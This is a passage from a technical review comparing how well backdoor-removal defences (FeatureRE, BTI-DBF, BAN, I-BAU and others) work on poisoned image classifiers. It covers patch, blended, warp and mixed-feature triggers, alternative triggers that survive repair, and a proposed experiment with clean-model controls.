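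The FeatureRE column isn't a fair test of the method. Xu, Liu and colleagues treated it as an all-to-one defence and ran it only for label 0, although the published algorithm searches every pair of source and target classes. In this attack, only pictures from the last class get label 0, so even a perfect repair for that label would have lowered the ASR by only about a tenth, or roughly 9 points. The ASR barely changed, so FeatureRE apparently didn't block even that part of the attack.

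Wang and colleagues used the full search to detect all-to-all backdoors, but they didn't report removal results for them. Blocking all ten labels could be difficult. If each label needed its own mask covering 5% of the features and the masks didn't overlap, FeatureRE would have to flip half the layer. In their all-to-one tests, accuracy began to fall when 7% of the features were flipped.

### Filters and ISSBA

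The only evidence on removing filter backdoors with a feature-space method is one row in the FeatureRE paper, where the ASR fell from 98.98% to 0.29%. UNICORN reconstructed three kinds of filter trigger but didn't test removal, and the removal tests in BTI-DBF and BAN didn't include filters. None of these comparisons tested plain fine-tuning on a filter backdoor, so it's unclear whether filter backdoors are as easy to remove as warping backdoors or as persistent as patch backdoors.

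Wang and colleagues tested only detection on ISSBA. A removal test with FeatureRE or BTI-DBF would show whether their reconstructions work on ISSBA's hidden noise. The result might not matter much to a defender with plenty of clean pictures, because ordinary fine-tuning in *BackdoorMBTI* brought ISSBA's ASR below 3% without reducing accuracy.

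## Backdoors whose features are faint or mixed with benign ones

Patches and blended images are the oldest and simplest triggers, and Neural Cleanse detects most of the models that carry them. But feature-space repairs often remove them less effectively than they remove warps. FeatureRE brought the success rate of warp backdoors close to zero on CIFAR-10, but in one retest it left a patch backdoor working 99.79% of the time. Plain fine-tuning on clean images removed warps almost as well as FeatureRE did, and it also fails on patches and blended images.

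### Removing patches and blended images

The table gives benign accuracy (BA) and attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, from the papers that introduced BTI-DBF and BAN. The last column shows results for BAN's own repair, which does not reconstruct a trigger.

| Tests | Dataset | Trigger | Before repair | I-BAU | FeatureRE | BTI-DBF | Clean fine-tuning | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
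| BTI-DBF paper | CIFAR-10 | Patch | 92.82 / 99.88 | 90.67 / 1.33 | 91.53 / 35.42 | 92.00 / 1.36 | – | – |
| | CIFAR-10 | Blended | 93.08 / 97.31 | 88.57 / 0.56 | 92.86 / 40.50 | 91.60 / 7.92 | – | – |
| | GTSRB | Patch | 97.14 / 100 | 95.70 / 0.00 | 97.09 / 100 | 95.35 / 0.04 | – | – |
| | GTSRB | Blended | 96.64 / 99.97 | 95.78 / 0.03 | 92.19 / 100 | 94.84 / 0.38 | – | – |
| | ImageNet, 100 classes | Patch | 73.23 / 99.98 | 71.59 / 98.91 | 72.42 / 48.82 | 70.49 / 7.62 | – | – |
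| | ImageNet, 100 classes | Blended | 72.38 / 99.99 | 53.47 / 98.41 | 72.54 / 99.99 | 71.11 / 5.42 | – | – |
| BAN paper | CIFAR-10 | Patch | 93.37 / 99.41 | – | 93.15 / 99.79 | 91.26 / 13.12 | 92.93 / 87.81 | 92.06 / 1.97 |
| | CIFAR-10 | Blended | 94.60 / 100 | – | 93.20 / 39.28 | 91.86 / 100 | 93.07 / 99.99 | 92.72 / 4.10 |

On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the pixel-space method I-BAU reduces the attack success rate (ASR) to at most 1.33%, while FeatureRE leaves it between 35% and 100%. Both triggers suit I-BAU because it searches for a single change that works on the whole clean set. On the ImageNet subset, I-BAU fails on both triggers. Of the five methods Xu, Huang and colleagues compared, only BTI-DBF brings the ASR below 10% there. Their tests therefore show a weakness in FeatureRE, not in feature-space methods in general.

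On the blended GTSRB model, FeatureRE's flip lowered accuracy by 4.5 points without weakening the attack, so it must have changed features the model needs to classify ordinary traffic signs. On the patch model, the flip changed neither accuracy nor ASR, so the flipped features seem to have mattered for neither normal classification nor the attack.

Wang and colleagues report no removal results of their own for a blended image or an ordinary all-to-one patch. (Their appendix refers to a patch result in the main removal table, but the table doesn't contain one.) They do report that FeatureRE worked on two related attacks, cutting the ASR of an all-to-all patch from 92.02% to 1.15% and that of SIG's stripes from 99.09% to 1.22%, with less than a point of accuracy lost each time. The stripes cover the whole picture with one fixed pattern, much as a blended image does, so FeatureRE can evidently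 handle such triggers under some conditions.

Settings may explain part of the gap. Xu, Liu and colleagues say they ran FeatureRE's repair with its default settings, although they had found in detection tests that the defaults didn't work even for patches. The 99.79% is therefore weak evidence of how a well-tuned FeatureRE would perform. The blended results are more convincing because the two groups got similar results, 40.50% and 39.28%, using separately trained models and noise of different strengths.

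The groups disagree most about BTI-DBF on blended noise, where its designers measured an ASR of 7.92% after unlearning and Xu, Liu and colleagues measured 100%. A nearly full mask could explain the failure, but not why the designers didn't see it too. The designers' noise was half as strong, which may account for the difference, but neither group tested both strengths. Such differences are common in the field, and Abad and colleagues found significant inconsistencies in set-ups, metrics and assumptions about attackers across the papers they reviewed.

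Plain fine-tuning worked worst on the simple triggers. It lowered the patch's ASR only to 87.81% and barely lowered that of the blended noise, although the same training had removed warps, input-aware triggers and most of BppAttack. NAD, a variant of fine-tuning, showed the opposite pattern in the CIFAR-10 tests by Xu, Huang and colleagues, leaving an ASR of 2.98% on the patch and 3.29% on the blended noise, but 98.90% on BppAttack. Which backdoors survive fine-tuning must therefore depend on the details of the training as well as on the trigger.

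### Whether patches leave fainter features

Xu, Liu and colleagues argue that a patch backdoor leaves weaker marks in the model's late features than a warp does. They suggest that newer reconstruction methods overlook weak features because their added constraints favour strong ones. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, four of the five BAN researchers conjecture that the difference arises because the model needs more influential features to respond to an invisible trigger, which changes the pixels less than a visible one.

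Their main evidence comes from the feature mask, with the size penalty they added. They passed the features that the mask marks as benign and the remaining features to the head separately, and measured the classification error on clean images. If the remaining features belong to a strong backdoor, they should mislead the head and produce a large error.

| Trigger | Share of the layer outside the mask | Error from the benign features | Error from the remaining features |
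|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 72% | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Blended noise | 75% | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 10% | 0.06 | 2.34 |
| Input-aware | 4% | 0.03 | 2.25 |
| BppAttack | 13% | 0.09 | 2.80 |

The contrast between the first two rows and the others is weak evidence of faint features. The errors for the warp and the input-aware trigger are close to 2.30, the level of a uniform guess, so the remaining features may be too few for the head to classify the image. A head that confidently predicted a wrong label, and gave the true one a probability of only 1%, would have an error of 4.6. Xu, Liu and colleagues make this argument about the patch model without the penalty, but it applies equally to the warp and input-aware models, whose masks are nearly full even with the penalty. Only BppAttack's error is clearly higher than that of a uniform guess.

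The low errors are no easier to interpret, because most of the patch model's "remaining" features must be benign. The table therefore compares a large, mixed part of one model with a small part of another.

More importantly, none of these pictures carries a trigger. In the three-feature model used to explain FeatureRE, the backdoor feature $a_3$ is 0 on a clean picture, so it adds nothing to either error, whether the trigger would raise it to 4 or to 400.

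Yu (2026), in *InstantForget*, measured the effect of the real triggers directly, on CIFAR-10 models with the same ResNet-18 architecture. Relative to the clean features, the patch shifted the last block's features by 1.38, the warp by 1.09 and the blended image by 1.63. The cosine distances were 0.55 for the patch, 0.63 for the warp and 0.68 for the blended image. On these models, the patch wasn't clearly fainter than the warp, and the blended image had the largest effect by both measures.

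This doesn't flatly contradict BAN's measurements, because Yu poisoned 10% of the training pictures, twice the share that Xu, Liu and colleagues used for patches and blends. When they varied that share on patch models, the error from the remaining features was 0.35 with 5% poisoning, 2.06 with 10% and 4.27 with 50%. The jump between 5% and 10% may only reflect a fuller mask, but errors as high as 4.27 indicate features that cause the head to misclassify. By BAN's measure, then, a patch backdoor is faint only if the attacker poisons few pictures. The warp, input-aware and BppAttack models used those attacks' default settings, so comparing the attacks doesn't separate the effect of the trigger from that of the training.

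The fine-tuning results fit a slightly different idea, that patch features are inactive on clean pictures, however strongly the trigger activates them. Xu, Liu and colleagues say that ordinary fine-tuning fails because clean pictures don't activate the backdoor. In the three-feature model, the head multiplies $a_3$ by 2 when it scores the target label. If $a_3$ is 0, changing that 2 doesn't affect the scores, so the loss on clean pictures provides no gradient to change it. This idea would explain the warps as well only if their features were partly active on clean pictures, which none of these measurements tests.

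### BAN's repair: changing the weights to wake the backdoor

BAN activates the inactive features without a trigger by changing the model instead of the image. It multiplies each neuron's incoming weights by $1+\delta$ and its bias by $1+\xi$, then uses gradient ascent to search for the values of $\delta$ and $\xi$, within a cap, that most increase the error on clean images.

Suppose that on a clean picture the weighted inputs to $a_3$ add up to 10 and its bias is −10, so the feature is 0. BAN's detection tests on CIFAR-10 capped changes at 30%, which is enough to raise the weighted inputs to 13 and shrink the bias to −7, giving 13 − 7 = 6. The clean picture (3, 1, 0) becomes (3, 1, 6), and the target label scores 13 against the true class's 3, as if the trigger were present. A search for the most damaging change should find one like this, because a backdoored model has been built to switch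 to the target label when this feature is active.

BAN then fine-tunes the model to classify the picture correctly with and without the change:

$$\min_{w,b}\; L\big(f(x;\,w,b),\,y\big)+\lambda\,L\big(f(x;\,(1+\delta)w,\,(1+\xi)b),\,y\big)$$

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning. The second trains the model to weaken the path to the target label, which clean images alone didn't do. Xu, Liu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 and train for 25 passes. I-BAU has the same two-sided structure, but it looks for the worst change to the pixels. BAN uses its feature mask only for detection, not for repair.

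The fine-tuning control used the same settings without the second term, so the comparison isolates that term's effect. Adding the term lowered the ASR from 87.81% to 1.97% for the patch and from 99.99% to 4.10% for the blended noise, while accuracy was less than one point lower than in the control in both cases. The reconstruction methods have no equally clean comparison. For patches, the repair also worked at every poisoning rate from 1% to 50%, with a final ASR between 1.01% and 3.56%.

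ANP, an earlier defence, makes similar changes to the weights to find suspicious neurons, then removes them. On the same kinds of model, it reduced the patch's ASR to 2.13% but left the blended noise's ASR at 97.24%. Apparently, perturbing the weights was enough to locate the patch backdoor, while the blended one also required retraining.

BAN's weakest result is on the Swin transformer. After its repair, the patch attack still succeeded 2.91% of the time and the blended-noise attack 26.20%, and accuracy on the blended model fell by about six points. Both attacks succeeded at least 99.99% of the time after BTI-DBF. After plain fine-tuning, the patch attack succeeded 44.07% of the time and the blended attack 100%.

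### Attacks that mix the two kinds of feature

FeatureRE and BTI-DBF both need the backdoor to use features that ordinary classification can do without. An attacker who controls the training can try to prevent that. Wang and colleagues tested FeatureRE against such an attacker, who trains the model so that benign and backdoor features depend on each other:

| Attack | BA | ASR | FeatureRE's detection accuracy |
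|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 94.34% | 99.98% | 98% |
| Mixed features | 87.36% | 93.67% | 65% |

If half of the models in this test were clean, as in the main tests, guessing would be 50% accurate. If FeatureRE also raised one false alarm per 20 clean models, as before, an accuracy of 65% would mean that it found only 7 of 20 backdoored models.

Wang and colleagues emphasise the drawback for the attacker, and the drop in the model's accuracy from 94% to 87% is significant. But an attack that works 94% of the time is still useful, and a defender who downloads the finished model doesn't know how accurate it would otherwise have been. Wang and colleagues don't report whether the flip can repair these models.

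Wang and colleagues suspect that the clean-label attack mixes features without any such effort. Across five architectures, FeatureRE detected this attack with 80% to 90% accuracy, compared with 90% to 95% for warps. Removal suffered less, with the flip lowering the clean-label ASR from 86.94% to 2.62% and accuracy by about half a point. When Xu, Huang and colleagues tested their own version of the attack, the flip was less effective, lowering ASR from 88.83% to 10.49%, while I-BAU lowered it to 1.60%. If the features are mixed, they are still separate enough for the flip to remove most of the backdoor.

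Xu, Huang and colleagues later tested BTI-DBF against Adap-Blend, an attack that Xiangyu Qi and colleagues published in 2023, designed to make triggered and clean pictures harder to tell apart by their features. The attacked model had an accuracy of 94.68%, so the attack doesn't have to reduce accuracy, although its ASR was only 81.46%. BTI-DBF's unlearning reduced the ASR to 1.85% and accuracy to 92.28%. Xu, Huang and colleagues also designed a patch attack to defeat BTI-DBF's mask, and unlearning cut its ASR from 99.98% to 0.78%.

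These are good results for BTI-DBF, and *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* also reports that recent defences thoroughly mitigate Adap-Blend. They are weaker evidence about mixed features, because Xu, Huang and colleagues don't report how mixed the features in their models were. BTI-DBF may have succeeded because the attack left the backdoor and benign features largely separate. The designers of a defence also have little incentive to look for an attack that breaks it.

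SSDT, another attack meant to hide the backdoor's features, uses triggers that vary between pictures and work only on pictures from one class. Neural Cleanse and TABOR detected none of the 20 SSDT models in BAN's tests. Xu, Liu and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between SSDT's features and benign ones. A simpler explanation, at least for Neural Cleanse, is that it looks for a stamp that works on pictures from every class. FeatureRE's published algorithm avoids this problem by searching each pair of source and target classes.

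In the same test, Neural Cleanse flagged 18 of 20 models on the Adap attack. The paper calls this attack Adap-Blend in its text but Adap-Patch, a related attack, in its results, so it's unclear which one Neural Cleanse detected. Xu, Liu and colleagues report that BAN withstood both the Adap attack and SSDT, and that its fine-tuning removed the backdoors with a slight loss of accuracy.

On a small four-layer network without convolutions, BAN's mask hardly separated benign features from the rest. The error was 2.03 from the features it marked as benign and 2.34 from the others. The repair, which doesn't rely on the mask, still cut a patch trigger's attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 7.11% and lowered accuracy by about two points.

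### Removing the real trigger's direction

A repair may fail because the trigger was reconstructed poorly or because its features are hard to separate from benign ones. Yu's audit rules out the first cause by giving the defender the real trigger. It used three CIFAR-10 models for each of four attacks and 5,000 training images per model, with each image shown both with and without the trigger.

Yu subtracted the features of each clean picture from those of its triggered version, then found the directions that account for most of these differences. With $U$ for those directions and $h$ for a picture's features, the repair is a projection:

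$$h' = h - \alpha\,UU^{\top}h$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the entire component of $h$ along those directions. Yu tried up to 256 directions and values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1, and chose the setting with the lowest sum of ASR and lost accuracy.

| Trigger | ASR after projection | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 13.9% | 1.9 points |
| Warp (WaNet) | 68.3% | 2.3 points |
| Blended image | 88.8% | 2.0 points |
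| SIG | 94.1% | 0.8 points |

Only the patch backdoor comes close to being removed. FeatureRE shows nearly the opposite pattern, with poor results on patches and excellent ones on warps. LEACE, a method from other work that erases a concept from a model's features, did even worse with the same information, leaving an average ASR of 99.2%.

Yu explains the failures by comparing the target label's lead over the other labels with the amount by which projection shrinks that lead. The difference between the two is the lead that remains after projection, and over the 12 models it has a correlation of −0.98 with the share of pictures whose label changes. A strong correlation is almost guaranteed, because a picture keeps the target label exactly when some lead remains. The correlation doesn't explain why a warp keeps more of its lead than a patch.

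For all four triggers, the main direction is almost parallel to the weights that the head uses to score the target label, with a cosine similarity between 0.93 and 0.97. The head uses the same weights to recognize ordinary pictures of the target class. So even common attacks, which are not designed to mix backdoor features with benign ones, mostly move a picture's features towards those of the target class.

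FeatureRE can still leave a warp with an ASR of 0.04%. The result is solid, since Xu, Huang and colleagues got similar figures on their own CIFAR-10 models, as did Xu, Liu and colleagues on theirs. The ASR is most likely this low because flipping a feature lowers the target label's score more than deleting it does. Suppose a warp also weakens the true class's features, and turns (3, 1, 0) into (1, 2, 4). The true class now scores 1 and the target label 10. Deleting the third feature lowers the target label's score to 2, so the target label still wins. Flipping it lowers that score to −6, so the true class wins.

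In Yu's formula, a flip corresponds to $\alpha = 2$, but the audit tried values only up to 1. The best setting for every trigger was one direction with $\alpha = 1$, which suggests that a larger $\alpha$ might have lowered the ASR more.

The two repairs also change different features. Yu's projection works on 512 features, and its main direction can draw on all of them. FeatureRE selects about 410 of 8,192 individual activations by their effect on the label instead of by how far the trigger moves them. Flipping Yu's direction would probably ruin the classification of ordinary target-class pictures, which make up a tenth of CIFAR-10. FeatureRE's flip lowered accuracy by only 0.05 points on warps. Its mask must therefore select activations that the warp depends on and target-class pictures mostly don't, even though the trigger's overall direction overlaps heavily with that class. Running FeatureRE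 on Yu's models would test this explanation.

Yu's own repair, InstantForget, flags pictures whose features are unusually far from those of clean pictures. It replaces the flagged pictures' features with the average features of clean pictures outside the target class, rather than trying to remove the trigger's direction. The defender therefore has to know the target label. The average ASR over the four triggers fell to 7.1%, although the warp's was still 27.7%. Accuracy fell from 95.4% to 89.2%, because the threshold is set to flag about one clean picture in ten. All flagged pictures get identical features and therefore the same label, so the repair stops the attack without recovering the true class.

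How well triggered pictures stand out also depends on the network. InstantForget flagged only 10.1% of them on VGG16, no higher than the rate at which it flagged clean ones, and 27.2% on EfficientNet-B0. In the BAN retest, FeatureRE's detection was also worst on VGG16. With the same settings, InstantForget brought the average ASR below 1% on ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121.

Yu trained backdoored models to keep the features of triggered pictures close to those of clean ones. InstantForget still flagged 96.9% of the triggered pictures, but the attack success rate remained at 99.6%. InstantForget gave every flagged picture the same replacement features, so in these models those features must have produced the target label.

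## Whether removing one trigger removes the backdoor

All the removal results so far measure how often the attacker's own trigger works after a repair. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that this isn't enough. A model can learn to ignore the planted trigger and still keep the backdoor, they say, because many other changes to a picture cause the same reaction inside the network. They searched for such changes and found that repaired models are still easy to fool. But they didn't run the same search on clean models, so it's unclear how much of this weakness comes from the backdoor.

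### Many image changes, one region of feature space

A ResNet-18 reduces the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture to 512 features before it assigns a label, so many different pictures must have nearly the same features. Abad and colleagues compare this to a hash function, which compresses data of any length into a short code. Cryptographers design hash functions so that nobody can find two inputs with the same code, but backdoors aren't designed that way, so two different image changes may well "collide" by producing the same features. Abad and colleagues call such a change an alternative trigger.

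In the three-feature model used to explain FeatureRE, the trigger raises $a_3$, turning (3, 1, 0) into (3, 1, 4). Suppose the trigger is a yellow square, and unlearning trains the feature extractor to keep $a_3$ at 0 when the square is present. If a faint texture also raises $a_3$ to 4, it still produces the target label because the head hasn't changed.

The paper's abstract claims a proof that alternative triggers are inevitable, but the paper offers only an interpretation. It argues that a network compresses its input, so there should be several ways to cause the same shift in features. This is plausible, but it applies equally to a clean network and to any of its labels.

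### The backdoor direction

To find the shift that the real trigger causes, Abad and colleagues take pictures that the model classifies correctly and average their features with and without the trigger. The backdoor direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

$$d=\frac{\mu_{\text{triggered}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{triggered}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}\rVert}$$

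If the trigger always adds 4 to $a_3$ and changes nothing else, the direction is (0, 0, 1). Computing this direction requires the real trigger, so it is useful to researchers rather than defenders.

They tested the direction on a CIFAR-10 model with a patch backdoor. They moved the features of 100 clean images along $d$ in small steps and recorded the probability of the target label. The probability began at about 7%, reached about 90% at 0.6 of the distance the real trigger moves them, and was close to 100% at the full distance. Moving the features along this one direction is therefore enough to produce the target label.

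However, the test covers only one kind of trigger, and it doesn't show that the direction is specific to the backdoor. Moving features towards any class raises that class's score. Yu's audit found that a trigger's main direction is almost parallel to the head's weights for the target label, so a clean model might well produce a similar curve if someone moved its features towards the "airplane" class.

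Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, ran a stronger test by removing the direction instead of adding it. They worked with vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of small squares. With $r$ for the direction, scaled to length 1, they changed the weights $W$ of every layer that adds to the network's running representation of the picture:

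$$W_{\text{new}} = W - r r^{\top} W$$

After this change, the outputs of those layers no longer have any component along $r$. Across 33 models, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The models labelled 64.7% of triggered pictures correctly, up from 2.1%. The main exception was a blended-image trigger on CIFAR-100.

This worked far better than Yu's projection, which changed only the final features of a convolutional network. The choice of layers or the architecture could explain the difference. Karayalçin and colleagues tested only the original trigger afterwards, so their result doesn't show whether alternative triggers would still work.

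### What still works after a repair

Abad and colleagues then looked for alternative triggers in repaired models. For each picture, they searched separately for a limited change to the pixels that would produce the target label and move the features along the backdoor direction. The search used full access to the model's weights.

The two repairs tested on CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 models were BAN's, which trains a model to withstand harmful changes to its weights, and NAD. The NAD teacher was trained on unpoisoned data, which is more help than a real defender would have. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of the original and alternative triggers, where chance is about 10%.

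| Backdoor | Original, after BAN | Alternative, after BAN | Original, after NAD | Alternative, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| Blended image | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Input-aware | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

They also tried unlearning with the attacker's real trigger, which is the best result any reconstruction method could produce. Five passes of training on triggered images with their true labels brought the real trigger's attack success rate close to chance, except for input-aware triggers. Alternative triggers made before the unlearning often still worked, and a new search on the unlearned model found more. If these alternative triggers use the backdoor, unlearning with even a perfect reconstruction of the real trigger isn't enough to remove it.

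Unlearning on the alternative triggers themselves didn't help much either. The next table shows how often alternative triggers succeeded on CIFAR-10 after the model had trained on pictures containing them, with the true labels. Each colour value could change by at most 8 levels out of 255. For comparison, the first column shows an ordinary targeted attack, under the same limit, on the ResNet-18 models before any unlearning. Such an attack uses any small change that produces a chosen label, without regard to the backdoor direction.

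| Backdoor | Ordinary attack before unlearning, ResNet-18 | Alternative triggers after unlearning, ResNet-18 | Alternative triggers after unlearning, VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 98.18% | 97.70% | 97.42% |
| Blended image | 96.99% | 95.73% | 98.03% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 99.07% | 99.28% | 97.67% |
| Input-aware | 22.34% | 17.76% | 75.80% |

Abad and colleagues describe the input-aware backdoor as a partial exception, but the ordinary attack rarely worked on that ResNet-18 model in the first place. When they allowed changes of up to 32 levels, a new search still succeeded 73.75% of the time after unlearning.

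One round of training on a fixed set of pictures is also a weak defence against a search that adapts to each picture. But BTI-DBF trains its trigger generator further after each round of unlearning, so this failure doesn't show that BTI-DBF would fail too.

### Why the clean models matter

Classifiers without a backdoor are also vulnerable to targeted attacks. A high success rate for a trigger search on a repaired model is therefore evidence of a surviving backdoor only if the same search works less well on a clean model.

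Abad and colleagues report testing clean models only on images with the original trigger, which the models gave the target label about as often as expected by chance. They conclude that clean models have no backdoor region, but the result shows only that these models don't respond to that trigger. They don't report searching for alternative triggers on a clean model, either in the main paper or in its appendices.

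The three-feature model shows how the two explanations can look alike. As in the Ex-Ray example, a change that turns (3, 1, 0) into (3, 8, 0) produces the target label without changing the backdoor feature, $a_3$. Requiring the change to follow the backdoor direction doesn't fully rule this out. If the real trigger also raises $a_2$ and produces (3, 3, 4), the backdoor direction is about (0, 0.45, 0.89), and the change to (3, 8, 0) still has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with it.

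The paper's definitions make the distinction even less clear. It first describes the backdoor region as part of the feature space that the head assigns to the target label, but later defines it as all of that space. Under the second definition, every clean model has a backdoor region for every label, and any successful targeted attack reaches it.

Several of the paper's results suggest that ordinary vulnerability plays a large part. Its main experiments allow each colour value to change by up to 32 levels, four times the more common limit of 8. With that limit, the ordinary attack did at least as well as the guided search in all 12 combinations of dataset and backdoor on ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, the warp backdoor's real trigger worked only 60.29% of the time, while the guided search succeeded on every picture. The search may have activated the backdoor feature more strongly than the warp does,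 but it could equally have found another way to produce the label.

The paper doesn't say whether its BAN and NAD tests used a limit of 32 levels, as in its main results, or its default of 8. If the limit was 32, BAN lowered the guided search's success rate on the input-aware backdoor from 92.36% to 74.22%. If it was 8, the repaired model was probably much easier to fool than the original, since the ordinary attack had fooled the original only 22.34% of the time at that limit.

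Abad and colleagues show that their search follows the backdoor direction more closely than the ordinary attack does. But they measure this just before the final layer, where any picture that gets the target label has probably moved in that direction. Karayalçin and colleagues also checked earlier layers, using ordinary untargeted attacks, which try to cause any error. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the change in features and the backdoor direction in their CIFAR-100 models, where the attacker poisoned 10% of the training pictures.

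| Backdoor | Layer 7, target label | Layer 7, other labels | Layer 11, target label | Layer 11, other labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.29 | −0.02 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 0.72 | −0.18 | 0.73 | −0.06 |
| BppAttack | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 0.12 |

For the patch, the two groups of pictures differ only late in the network, and Karayalçin and colleagues attribute this difference mostly to the predicted label. For warps and BppAttack, the pictures that get the target label already follow the backdoor direction in the middle of the network. These results support Abad and colleagues on two of the triggers that feature-space methods were designed for, though the contrast for warps was weaker on CIFAR-10.

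The two groups disagree about how often untargeted attacks produce the target label. Abad and colleagues found that it was among the least common results, at 1.03% for the warp on CIFAR-10. In the corresponding vision transformer, Karayalçin and colleagues found that 1,203 of 3,200 attacked pictures (38%) got the target label. They cite earlier work on convolutional networks that also found a drift towards the target label, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

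### Evidence from studies that include clean models

Alternative triggers exist for patch backdoors. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) asked people who didn't know the real trigger to make patches that would activate a backdoor. One group of five participants made patches that worked 97% of the time on backdoored classifiers and 6% of the time on clean ones. Each patch worked unchanged on many pictures, so it was much more like a real trigger than a change computed separately for each picture. However, they studied only patches and didn't test whether the alternatives still worked after the classifier was repaired.

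Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) tested repaired models in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*. They looked for one small change that makes the original trigger work again on all pictures, altering pixel values by at most about 13 levels out of 255. They ran the same search on clean models. The results for repaired models are averages over several backdoors and six defences.

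| Network and dataset | Clean models | Repaired models |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 53.33% | 67.14% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% |

In every row, the search worked better on repaired models than on clean ones, which suggests that part of the backdoor survives. But on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it also worked 85% of the time on the clean model. The alternative triggers that Abad and colleagues found succeeded 63% to 87% of the time after BAN and NAD. These figures aren't directly comparable because the models and searches differ, but success rates that high don't require a backdoor.

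Even the gap of 9 points in the first row is partly due to repairs that failed. Neural Cleanse, one of the six defences, left four of the seven triggers working exactly as before, but those models are still counted as repaired. After I-BAU, the average was 84.77%, about the same as for clean models, but the figure was 21.78% on the input-aware backdoor and at least 89% on the other six. The gap of 31 points on Tiny-ImageNet is better evidence of a surviving backdoor, because the search failed more often on the clean models there.

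Zhu and colleagues also compare hidden activations directly. They identify the neurons that react most to the trigger in the backdoored model, then measure how similarly the neurons in the same positions behave in the repaired model. Their scale runs from 0 for a clean model to 1 for the original backdoored one, and repaired models often score high. These scores probably overstate how much of the backdoor remains, because even a perfectly repaired model could score well above 0. A repaired model starts from the backdoored model's weights, so its neurons keep much of their old role, whereas neurons in the same positions of a separately trained clean model may do something unrelated.

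### What this means for FeatureRE and BTI-DBF

Abad and colleagues call for defences that target the backdoor region itself instead of a particular trigger. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (2025) takes this approach by penalising movement towards the trigger in hidden activation space during fine-tuning. Abad and colleagues did not test FeatureRE or BTI-DBF.

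If their argument is right, FeatureRE may have an advantage because its flip acts on the backdoor features regardless of how the picture was changed. The yellow square and the faint texture would both end up as (3, 1, −4). This works only if the mask covers the right features, and the flip wouldn't stop an ordinary attack that produces (3, 8, 0). BTI-DBF could leave the texture working as a trigger if its U-Net never produces anything similar.

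In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested how easily repaired models relearn a backdoor. They retrained the models for five passes on 1,000 pictures, a few of which carried the original trigger and the attacker's label. The backdoor quickly came back after every practical repair they tried, including BTI-DBF, but not in models that had unlearned the real trigger. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 5% poisoning, those models had an average ASR of 1.34% before retraining and 2.22% after. Clean models also kept a low ASR, so the few triggered pictures alone don't explain the backdoor's quick return.

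This shows that unlearning works less well with BTI-DBF's reconstructed triggers than with the real one. It doesn't contradict the finding that alternative triggers survive unlearning with the real trigger, because Min and colleagues tried to bring back the same trigger the model had learned to ignore.

In a second experiment, they left the repaired models unchanged and searched for small changes to the pictures that would reactivate the backdoor. The first changes they found also fooled clean models, so they penalised changes that worked on a model that had unlearned the real trigger, used as a stand-in for a clean one. With this penalty, the changes raised the ASR by an average of 66 percentage points across five repairs, including BTI-DBF, and had little effect on clean models. This is stronger evidence of a surviving backdoor than the results from Abad and colleagues. However, the changes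 worked only on pictures that already carried the original trigger, so they aren't independent alternatives to it.

PAM, a training method proposed by Min and colleagues, can make BTI-DBF's reconstructed pictures more useful. Before computing each update, it moves the weights part of the way back towards the backdoored model, so the model has to classify the reconstructed pictures correctly even at weights where the backdoor is stronger. In the same CIFAR-10 setting, the average ASR was 2.24% after PAM and rose only to 4.55% after retraining. PAM lowered accuracy by about two points.

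For ISSBA, one of the four attacks in that average, PAM cut the ASR from 96.38% to 1.24%, and retraining raised it to 3.31%. The protection was weaker on Tiny-ImageNet, where retraining brought ISSBA's ASR back up to 14.26%. Min and colleagues also used different step sizes for different attacks on CIFAR-10. They suggest that defenders choose the step size by watching clean accuracy, but that may not give the best setting for an unknown attack.

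### An experiment that would decide the matter

To make the missing comparison, researchers would train clean and backdoored models on the same data and check that the real triggers work nearly every time. They would then repair the backdoored models separately with FeatureRE, BTI-DBF, unlearning with the real trigger, and plain fine-tuning. The clean models would go through each repair too, because fine-tuning can change how easy a model is to fool. Finally, researchers would run the same search on every model, with FeatureRE's flip switched on for the models it repaired.

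The search should cover every label, not only the attacker's. Suppose it reaches the attacker's label 75% of the time in a repaired model, but only 30% of the time in clean models, and it also reaches the repaired model's other labels only 30% of the time. That gap would be good evidence that the backdoor survives. If all the rates were about 30%, the repaired model would be no more vulnerable than a clean one.

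The limit on pixel changes has to be small enough that the search usually fails on clean models. If every search succeeds, the success rates can't differ between clean and backdoored models. Researchers should also look for single changes that work on many pictures. Abad and colleagues leave this to future work, and say that such changes would be the strongest evidence for a stable backdoor region.
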